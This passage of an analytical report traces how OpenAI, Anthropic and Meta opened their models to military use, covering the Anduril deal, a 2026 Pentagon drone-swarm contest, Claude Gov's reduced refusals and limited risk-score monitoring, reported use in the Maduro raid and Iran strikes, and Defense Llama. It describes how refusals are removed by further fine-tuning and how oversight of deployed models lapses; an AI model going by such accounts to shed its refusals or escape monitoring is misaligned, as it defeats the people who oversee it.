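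The argument also relies on the target having no crew, and the joint statement was imprecise about this. It described American forces as facing threats from "emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms", the latter meaning older crewed aircraft. That phrase is part of the background, and the next sentence narrows the work to counter-drone systems, so it is weak evidence of a plan to target pilots. But in the same statement Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, spoke of "urgent Air Defense capability gaps across the world", and air defence normally includes shooting down crewed aircraft. If the work extended to those aircraft, OpenAI could still argue self-defence, but it could no longer say that nobody on the other side gets hurt.

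Some defensive equipment can be distinguished from weapons. A jammer that cuts a drone's signal, for example, would be hard to use to attack a building. Training a model on drone data also limits its other uses, since learning to recognise quadcopters teaches it little about choosing buildings to strike.

The software is much harder to classify. Combining reports, ranking threats and suggesting responses are also the main tasks in planning an attack, and Lattice is a general command platform. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that Anduril is developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. Even a purely defensive system can support an offensive, for example by guarding the airfield that bombers take off from. OpenAI eventually accepted something like this view in its 2026 principles, which do not rely on a distinction between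 offence and defence.

### Staff objections and management's answer

Some OpenAI employees raised these problems within hours of the announcement. The Washington Post saw messages from an internal forum, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* quotes its account. Employees asked how OpenAI could keep Anduril's systems from also using its technology against aircraft with human pilots, or stop the military from deploying those systems in other ways. They wanted more transparency from OpenAI's leaders.

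One employee thought OpenAI was playing down the obvious implications of doing business with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. A third argued that defensive uses still militarised AI, and noted that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, began as a system to defend North America against air attacks. Other employees supported the deal and were glad that the company allowed the discussion.

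Executives acknowledged the concerns quickly. They repeated that the work was limited to defensive systems, and argued that militaries under elected governments should have the best technology because authoritarian governments would not hold back. Some employees replied that the United States had sold weapons to authoritarian allies. The executives also said that military projects could help the government understand AI and prepare for its use by adversaries. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI's policy team had vetted the project and that the company had held feedback sessions with staff on its national security work.

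Management had a reasonable case for working with the military. But the employees' most practical question was how OpenAI would control Anduril's use of the model, and the reported replies don't describe a way to do this. OpenAI could in principle have kept the model on its own servers, reserved a right to inspect how Anduril used it, or barred its use against crewed aircraft in the contract. It may have done some of this. In their joint statement, the companies promised "robust oversight" but didn't say who would carry it out.

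### No public results

Two years later, neither company has publicly announced a product, test or deployment from the partnership. There is no public record of an OpenAI model helping to stop a drone, or of anyone using the technology against a crewed aircraft. When The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reviewed OpenAI's defence work in 2026, it reported only the partnership's announcement and the staff dispute.

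The companies may have built something that the Pentagon keeps secret, or they may have explored the idea and dropped it without announcing it. Either way, outsiders can't check whether the work stayed defensive, which was the promise that mattered most to the staff.

### The 2026 contest to command drones by voice

OpenAI's next known drone project was about directing drones instead of stopping them. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards for software that would let one person command a fleet of drones, boats and ground vehicles in ordinary language. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls this software an "orchestrator". The unit ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, a programme that had tried to buy thousands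 of autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed an important delivery goal, but Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) says the number of drones is a smaller problem than the number of people needed to fly them, because commanders cannot spare a soldier for each drone.

The contest had five phases over six months, and companies had to pass each phase to reach the next. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* gives examples of the orders that entrants had to handle. One was "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which is a matter of geometry. Another told the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out that order, the software needs a definition of a threat. The model is only translating if a human has already supplied the definition,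 but if it has to infer one from context, it is making a judgement about possible targets.

The contest openly covered weapons as well as formations. Michael Dodd, a senior official, said the winning software would directly affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles. The later stages included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints a Bloomberg report.

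OpenAI had a small part in a US drone swarm trial. It joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, and its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, sources told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). The technology would not operate the swarm, connect weapons or have authority over targets. One of the partners, Applied Intuition, makes software for autonomous vehicles. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would ensure its tools were used in line with its policies, DroneDJ (2026) reported.

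xAI went much further. It and SpaceX, which was then absorbing it, entered together and were reportedly collaborating on the entire project, as The Decoder relays from Bloomberg. Their bid therefore had no publicly reported limit like OpenAI's, in a contest whose later phases ran from finding targets to attacking them. This was a change for Musk, who signed an open letter in 2015 warning about autonomous weapons and had argued against making "new tools for killing people", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

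Axios first reported that xAI was the only frontier company bidding in its own right, but later reports showed that Anthropic and Google had also applied. Anthropic proposed that Claude should translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, which was more than OpenAI had offered to do. A source told NDTV that the proposal excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions, and that Anthropic thought it respected the company's red lines because a human could monitor the system and stop it. The Pentagon did not select Anthropic's proposal. It did select Google, which withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, officially because of a lack of "resourcing".

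OpenAI's limit made some practical difference. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they worried about putting generative AI into weapons platforms and thought it important to confine it to translating commands. A bad translation can still send drones to the wrong place, but a commander can check the translated instruction before approving it, which is much harder to do with a swarm's moment-to-moment behaviour.

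But the limit applied only to OpenAI's component, not to the swarm. In 2024, the company had justified its work with Anduril by saying that it would protect people from drones. That argument does not cover an orchestrator that could pass on an order to attack people with drones. Lucy Suchman had earlier objected that a ban on weapons leaves a company free to supply the systems around them. Her objection fits this bid better than anything OpenAI did in 2024.

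OpenAI might also have had trouble enforcing the limit. The contest's guidance warned that enemy jamming could cut the software off from its human commander, and that the orchestrator might eventually have to run on its own "without access to the cloud". StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reported that OpenAI had not yet finalised its agreements with the bidders, but planned to supply only an open-source model and help installing it. Such a model can run on a vehicle in the field, where OpenAI could not monitor or withdraw it. Two weeks after news of the bid, Fortune reported Altman's promise to keep OpenAI's models off "edge systems", but it is unclear whether he meant the promise to cover the contest too.

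The six-month schedule should have ended around August 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have named a winner publicly.

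## Anthropic and Palantir: from intelligence analysis to military operations

Anthropic had no general ban on military customers. It widened what the military could do with Claude by writing exceptions into government contracts. Most of those contracts are not public, so outsiders have had to follow the change through company announcements, press reports and, since March 2026, court documents from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

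### The exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic's general rules were hard to reconcile with intelligence work. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, barred customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, breaking into computer systems, designing or making weapons, and facilitating "any act of violence" against people or property. An analyst who used Claude to follow an arms dealer's phone calls would have broken the rule on tracking.

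The same policy gave Anthropic a way round its own rules. It could sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailored the restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. On 26 June it announced a set of these exceptions in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. "Carefully selected" agencies could now use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", and the company gave three examples:

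- combating human trafficking;
- identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns;
- warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomats to prevent or deter them.

Anthropic kept every other restriction, naming those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Its undated help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, added domestic surveillance to the list. Since the exceptions covered only analysis, the general bans on facilitating violence and on "battlefield management applications" presumably still applied to these agencies.

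The help page also lists what Anthropic would consider when choosing customers: an agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how far independent and democratic bodies oversaw it, and its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. The company did not name the agencies it had selected.

The exceptions applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a level on Anthropic's scale for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. A year later, the company announced special models for national security customers without mentioning a safety level, so it is unclear whether this condition still applied.

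Most of the announcement was about civilian government. Anthropic was putting two Claude 3 models on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government. Anthropic suggested that officials might use the models to improve public services, review documents and, in the future, coordinate disaster relief.

### What each company did in the Palantir arrangement

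On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would work with Amazon to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir had made Claude available in its Artificial Intelligence Platform earlier that month.

Anthropic supplied the model. Palantir hosted it in its own secure environment, built it into its software and sold the result to the government. Amazon provided the underlying computing and SageMaker, a service for running AI models. The military's contract was therefore with Palantir, which had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A Pentagon memorandum from March 2026 likewise refers to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

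Palantir's environment was accredited at Impact Level 6, one of the Pentagon's security grades for cloud computing. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*, a news report from the time, explains that such systems can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. Claude reached this level about three months before the Pentagon authorised Microsoft's OpenAI service for secret information.

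The advertised tasks were mostly office work on a very large scale: processing complex data, spotting patterns and trends, and reviewing and preparing documents. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that 78 AI agents running on Claude and Palantir's software had cut an insurance underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He promised the US government "and its allies" the same advantage.

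One advertised task, less like office work than the others, was to help officials "make more informed decisions in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". Approving an airstrike is a time-sensitive decision, so this wording could cover military operations without mentioning them.

The wording also left unclear whether the ban on "battlefield management applications" that was still in Anthropic's general policy applied to Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic may have agreed different terms with Palantir from the start, or it may have read the phrase as covering only the tracking of individuals, but the public documents don't show which.

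### Claude Gov

From March 2025, the Pentagon used a separate set of models called Claude Gov through Palantir and other partners. Anthropic announced them that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. By then, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were using them, and only users in classified environments had access. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could operate at the top secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

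Anthropic built the models with feedback from its government customers. It said they were better at understanding intelligence documents, interpreting cybersecurity data and handling the languages and dialects that matter to national security. It suggested uses "from strategic planning and operational support to intelligence analysis and threat assessment", a much broader range than it had offered in June 2024.

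The models also refuse less. A commercial version of Claude may decline to work with classified documents. This is a reasonable precaution when the user could be anyone, but it makes the model useless to an intelligence officer. Anthropic's announcement mentioned fewer refusals only for classified material. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) listed more kinds of requests that Claude Gov was less prone to refuse: "handling classified documents, military operations, or threat analysis".

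The commercial model and Claude Gov differ even more in monitoring. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial model has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a "limited monitoring safeguard", which scores prompts for risk and records the scores. It cannot block requests or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

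If an officer asked Claude Gov for help with something the policy forbade, the safeguard might record a high score while the model answered anyway. Someone at the Pentagon or one of its contractors would then have to read the log, recognise the problem and decide to tell Anthropic. It is unclear who, if anyone, reviews the scores.

### What the Pentagon could do by January 2026

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers had changed a good deal by January 2026. The table compares the June 2024 terms with the court's description of the later policy in an August 2026 order, which drew on evidence from the company.

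| Use | June 2024 exceptions | January 2026 policy for Pentagon suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | Outside the exceptions, and tracking people without consent was prohibited | "Certain" collection allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations prohibited | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design or use prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited; other limits not public |
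| Surveillance at home | Domestic surveillance prohibited, according to the help page | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited |
| Battlefield management | Prohibited by the general policy | Not public |
| Disinformation and censorship | Prohibited | Not public |

The change is clearest on cyber operations. Anthropic's general policy of 2024 prohibited unauthorised access to any computer or network, and the exceptions did not alter that rule. Even if a lawful operation by the US government was never "malicious", as Anthropic might argue, the company must have relaxed the rule on unauthorised access for the Pentagon at some point in the following 19 months. It does not appear to have announced when.

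The step from analysis to collection is smaller but still matters. Under the 2024 exceptions, Claude could help an analyst understand a message that a spy agency had already intercepted. By 2026, it could also help with some of the intercepting. The court did not define the word "certain", so it is unclear how much.

The prohibitions became narrower as well. Monitoring one American is domestic surveillance but not *mass* surveillance, and a soldier who aims and launches a missile is using a weapon without engaging in *autonomous* warfare. The Pentagon's policy may have contained other limits on surveillance and weapons, since Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the policy prohibited autonomous warfare and mass surveillance "among other things".

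Anthropic's red lines on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were what remained of much broader bans after it had made exceptions for the government. In late 2025 it also offered to give up most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon. Anthropic said in its complaint that its policy had "always prohibited" both uses. That is true, because a ban on all weapons includes autonomous ones, but the 2024 policy did not mention autonomous warfare.

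Anthropic, meanwhile, tightened its rules for ordinary customers. The *Usage Policy* in force in late November 2026 forbids them from building software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" or putting weapons on drones. The policy still prohibits battlefield management and still lets Anthropic write different terms for governments.

### What Anthropic has confirmed

Anthropic has described the military's use of Claude in general terms. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that the Pentagon and other agencies were using Claude extensively for "intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations, and more" (Anthropic, 2026). A week later, the company repeated the list and said it was proud of "supporting frontline warfighters".

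Amodei's statement is better evidence than any leak about a particular mission. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had a reason to stress how useful Claude was, but the Pentagon did not contest that. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei two days before the statement. Of the uses Amodei listed, only intelligence analysis had been prominent in the 2024 announcements. Planning operations, which he also listed, is considerably closer to the use of force than intelligence analysis is.

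In its March complaint, Anthropic relied on a New York Times report to describe Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. That claim is uncertain because Microsoft had been authorised to offer OpenAI's GPT-4o for top secret work since early 2025. It may still have been accurate, since authorisation doesn't show that anyone used the model.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

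On 3 January 2026, American special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They also bombed sites across Caracas, and Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*.

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters repeated the report the same day in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. In *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid*, Axios cited two sources of its own, who said the military had used Claude *during* the operation.

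Officials later made the reports more credible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, complained in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active military operations. The passages quoted by the court do not name the operation, but he told a similar story on the *All-In* podcast that week and linked it to the Maduro raid. According to Fortune, he said he had feared that the software might fail or refuse a request in "the next fight like this one". That fear makes most sense if American forces had relied on Claude in the raid.

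The military therefore probably used Claude somewhere in the operation, but what Claude did is unknown. The Wall Street Journal, in a story that To Vima republished, noted that AI tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones. This is a general description of the technology, not evidence that Claude flew drones over Caracas. The Journal also did not rule out that the military had used other companies' models for unclassified tasks.

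The raid does not seem to have broken Anthropic's rules. The Guardian pointed out that the company's terms prohibit using Claude for violent ends, but those terms were written for ordinary customers, and the Pentagon's suppliers had different ones. Michael considered the use "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with Palantir, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Their agreement is fairly convincing because the two men agreed about very little else that month.

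Anthropic would not publicly confirm or deny the reports. A spokesperson told Fox News, in a story carried by WRGA News, that the company could not comment on "any specific operation, classified or otherwise".

After the raid, Anthropic privately asked Palantir whether the military had used its model. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but an administration official told Axios it suggested that the company "might not approve". The court found nothing in the Pentagon's record to show whether the executive who raised the matter was worried about Claude's performance, about morality or about something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the model's use.

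### The Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The order gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, so the military could keep using Claude in the meantime.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with an AI platform that ran Claude.

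That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This rate is a poor measure of Claude's contribution because it covers the whole platform, including computer-vision tools that predate language models, and because planners had probably prepared much of the target list before the war began.

"Target identification" could mean several things. Claude might have summarised reports about a site so that an analyst could judge what it was. It might have searched thousands of documents for sites that matched a commander's description. Or it might have recommended which sites to strike, though Defense One denies this in its account of the targeting process. The Journal and Defense One could both be right if Claude helped analysts find and describe possible targets while other tools and people made the recommendations.

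Several news organisations reported that the military used Claude in the campaign, which is good evidence that it did. Anthropic's lawyers wrote on 9 March that the Pentagon was "reportedly" still using Claude in its most important missions, citing press reports rather than the company's own knowledge. The evidence about targeting is weaker, because no official has publicly explained what Claude did.

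### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the attack killed at least 175 people, including scores of young children. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* cites lower counts. Iranian authorities and Amnesty International both counted 168 dead, while an Iranian lawyer prosecuting the case gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils.

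Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a part, because the military was still investigating. Months later, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Amnesty International USA noted that a Senate committee had voted to restrict Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon released them.

When Bloomberg asked in June whether the military had used Claude in the strike, Amodei also said he did not know what role it had played, and called the attack "a really terrible thing to happen". But he was sure that it had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

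These answers are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it cannot know from its own evidence who made the final decision. Amodei may have relied on what officials told him, or on a general understanding of how the military approves strikes. Either would be a reasonable basis for his belief, but he would not have verified it himself.

Even if Amodei was right and a human made the final decision, that would show only that the strike was not autonomous warfare. A model could still have summarised an old report as if it were current, and an officer short of time could have approved the target based on that summary. There is no public evidence that this happened in Minab, or that Claude had any role in choosing the target.

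Four human rights and technology groups had made a similar point to the court in March, in a brief that supported neither side. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) summarises their argument that Anthropic's red line, by concentrating on *fully* autonomous warfare, does not address the danger that semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians. They seem right about this gap, since every reported military use of Claude, including the uses closest to killing, falls on the permitted side of that line.

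### Why Anthropic cannot see or stop a use

Anthropic's part in a classified deployment ends before the military starts using the model. Anthropic trains the model and passes it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

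Once the Pentagon approves Claude, the model runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. The company cannot read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also cannot send an update to change Claude's behaviour. It would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to test and install that one too.

Anthropic had a strong motive to emphasise all this in court. The Pentagon had accused it of keeping a hidden way into Claude that would let it disable the model during a war, and its best defence was that it had no such access. But the government produced no evidence to the contrary, and by August it had largely abandoned the accusation. The court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

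The same facts make the usage policy very hard to enforce. In February, when reporters asked about the Maduro raid, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance". In April, Anthropic told an appeals court in a brief that it did not have "the ability to enforce the usage policy in Department operational deployments". The two statements are compatible only if ensuring compliance means agreeing on the rules with Palantir and trusting users to follow them. In 2024, Anthropic had also promised to evaluate its government partnerships "and their impacts" regularly. For classified work, it can do so only with information that its customers choose to share.

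On 27 February, Anthropic (2026) said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two red lines had "not affected a single government mission". The company meant this as reassurance that its limits had not hindered the military. But it could see so little of those missions that it could not tell whether the military had respected the red lines or had crossed them without telling the company.

Secrecy only partly explains the arrangement. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and some Anthropic employees held personal clearances, so the Pentagon could in principle have let them read the risk scores or a sample of the logs. But a clearance does not entitle anyone to see a particular operation, and a military has obvious reasons not to want a supplier reviewing its war plans.

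Anthropic has some influence before deployment. It decides what the model learns to refuse, and the model keeps those refusals on a network where outside filters and account bans are no use. However, Anthropic deliberately relaxed this safeguard for Claude Gov. It can also decline to supply the next model, or sue a customer for breach of contract if it learns of a breach.

### Anthropic's case for supplying the military

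In the February statement, Amodei justified this work by the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". Anthropic had therefore sought out the work, and Amodei counted it as an achievement that his company was the first to put a frontier model on classified networks and in the national laboratories.

The argument has built-in limits. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI *within* democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A democracy that used AI to watch its whole population would lose part of what the technology was supposed to protect. Anthropic also thinks existing law is inadequate here, because it predates machines that can assemble and analyse so much information about so many people.

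Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is less permanent. Its lawyers wrote that Claude cannot do such work responsibly without human oversight "at least at present", so a more reliable model might remove the objection.

The argument is also most open to challenge on reliability. In its complaint, Anthropic conceded that Claude can confidently state false information and give different answers to the same prompt. The company treats these faults as disqualifying when Claude would act alone, but as acceptable when a person checks its work. That distinction is sensible if the person has time and a separate source of information, but it is much less reassuring in a campaign that hits 1,000 targets in a day.

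The political part of the case has changed since 2024. Anthropic's original example was using intelligence to warn of a possible attack so that diplomats could prevent it. The military has since reportedly used Claude in a raid to seize a foreign president and in a bombing campaign that the United States helped to start. One can argue that either operation served the defence of democracies, but Anthropic does not claim a right to decide. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

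## Meta opens Llama to national security users

Meta had less control over who used its models than Anthropic, which could not see what the military did with Claude but could choose who received it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and relied on a licence to limit who used them and for what. In November 2024 it relaxed the licence for the US government. Chinese military researchers had already used Llama by then, without asking Meta for permission.

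### The ban and the exception

Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". In the Llama 3 version, the first item listed is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". As with OpenAI's old ban, it is unclear whether this covers harmless work for an army, such as payroll. The policy was less of a concern for civilian agencies. Meta (2024) told the US Commerce Department in March that agencies across the government were already building tools on Llama 2 to improve their services.

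On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partners. Six were cloud or software companies (Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake) and three were consultancies (Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte). The other five, Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, all do a lot of defence work. The list began with "including", so other companies may also have had permission.

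Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, first gave the example of Oracle, which was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and get planes flying again. Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code and analyse data. Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama on secure clouds, and IBM offered it to agencies that ran their own data centres.

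Clegg's first example was aircraft repair, but he also said that Scale AI was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". OpenAI had started its military work with cybersecurity and veterans' health, and Anthropic with intelligence analysis. Meta's stated purpose was broad from the start because its first list already included operational planning.

Meta kept its general ban on military use. *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, described the change as an exception for American agencies and their contractors, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the military clause for the next generation of models in 2025. Anyone else must ask Meta for permission. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to email about prohibited uses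 and says it will consider each request case by case. The page does not list the requests Meta has granted.

AIhub (2024) wrote that Meta's decision appeared to contravene its own policy, and saw a moral dilemma for people who use Facebook or WhatsApp, since some versions of those services run on Llama. The first complaint is weak, because a company that writes a licence can waive parts of it. A better complaint is that Meta announced no narrower limits for its approved users to replace the ban, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept prohibitions on weapons or surveillance when they began allowing military use. According to the Bloomberg story, Meta would have no say in what its approved users did. A spokesperson said that it was up to countries to use AI ethically and lawfully. Clegg pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set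 of legally non-binding principles that the United States and many allies have endorsed.

### The Chinese military's Llama

Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2, training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted the tool, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence and supply reliable information for operational decisions. They hoped to apply it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

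It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers who built it reported that it beat some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether the army was using the tool. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the training data "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most models. That comparison is misleading because developers need trillions of tokens to build a model from scratch, whereas the ChatBIT researchers started with one that Meta had already trained and provided for free.

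Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aircraft maker with ties to the military, used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming. Another paper described using Llama to help police process large amounts of data.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its policy. GZERO Media reported that Meta also said it had taken action against the developers, without specifying what, and called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" to the global competition.

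Meta must have been preparing the exception for US agencies for longer than the three days between the Reuters story and Clegg's post. Scale AI launched a military version of Llama on the same day as the post, after about a year of work, and Meta's chief strategy officer endorsed it in the launch announcement. The week before, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that he wanted the public sector to adopt Llama "across the US government". The Reuters story may still have affected the timing or tone of Clegg's post, which warned that China was racing to develop open models of its own but did not mention that Chinese researchers were using Meta's.

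Meta also had a political reason to present Llama as an American asset. According to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul responded to the Reuters story by calling for the ENFORCE Act. That bill could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models.

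### American leadership and an unenforceable list

Clegg's main argument was that the world would settle on a common open-source standard for AI, as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. If American models became that standard, the economic benefits would go to the United States instead of China, and US allies could build on technology shaped by democratic values. Military adoption would help establish Llama as the standard and would also help Meta, whose open-source strategy depends on its models being widely used.

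This argument has some merit, but it is hard to reconcile with a list of permitted users. A model can become a world standard only if the whole world can download it, including the Chinese army. Clegg's case for openness gives no reason to think Meta could limit the military benefits to the United States and its allies.

Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta cannot stop them from using it by closing an account or blocking requests. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user shares or publishes them.

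The refusals that Meta trained into the model are the remaining safeguard. Klyman found that the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid corresponded closely to its use policy. But anyone with the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Scale AI did this for the Pentagon with Meta's approval, and the same methods would work for a laboratory in Beijing.

RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, made the same point about enforcement, using ChatBIT as its example (RSIS, 2025). William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar".

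The licence still matters to companies that worry about being sued, so before November 2024 the ban must have deterred American contractors much more than it deterred the Chinese army. The exception removed that disadvantage, which is the best defence of what Meta did. For the same reason, the remaining ban mostly restrains law-abiding firms in countries Meta has not approved.

### More countries

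Meta's list of approved countries grew quickly. On the day of Clegg's announcement, a spokesperson confirmed that the exception also covered similar agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. The list did not include Israel.

On 23 September 2025, Meta extended the exception again, to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Galvin, 2025). The US government had approved Llama for its own federal agencies a day earlier, according to The Sun (Malaysia). In under eleven months, the exception had grown from one country to ten, plus two international bodies.

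Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, called the extension of Llama to US allies a "step-by-step approach" in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). He said Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government, and named 19 partners for the allied work, including Google's cloud business and EdgeRunner AI.

Kaplan promoted the same features that make the licence hard to enforce. Governments could download Llama without sending sensitive data to an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on secret material, run it at various levels of classification and put specialised versions on devices in the field. A defence ministry also benefits because the supplier cannot cut off a model the ministry already holds. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier might want to do so.

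### Defense Llama

Scale AI's product is the clearest example of what contractors did with the permission. The company prepares data for training AI models and has long worked for the military, and Fortune (2024) noted that Meta was one of its investors. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) advertised a version of Llama 3 for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities". In its main example, which was defensive, a planner could ask how an enemy might attack an American base and then work out how to counter the attack.

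In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's federal business, said a special model was needed because ordinary models refused questions about warfare even on secure military networks. He said an officer in an exercise who got the answer "You should seek a diplomatic solution" would slam the laptop shut.

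Scale AI therefore trained Llama on examples drawn from military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. To get the tone right, its staff gave the model examples of preferred answers based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. In a demonstration, Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model refused to answer, while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare and proxy groups.

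Tadross said that some people in combatant commands and other military groups could already use the model, but would not name the units or the classified networks. He said this on the day Meta announced the exception, so Llama had reached military users while Meta's published policy still banned military work. Meta had presumably agreed to this privately, since it had helped develop the product.

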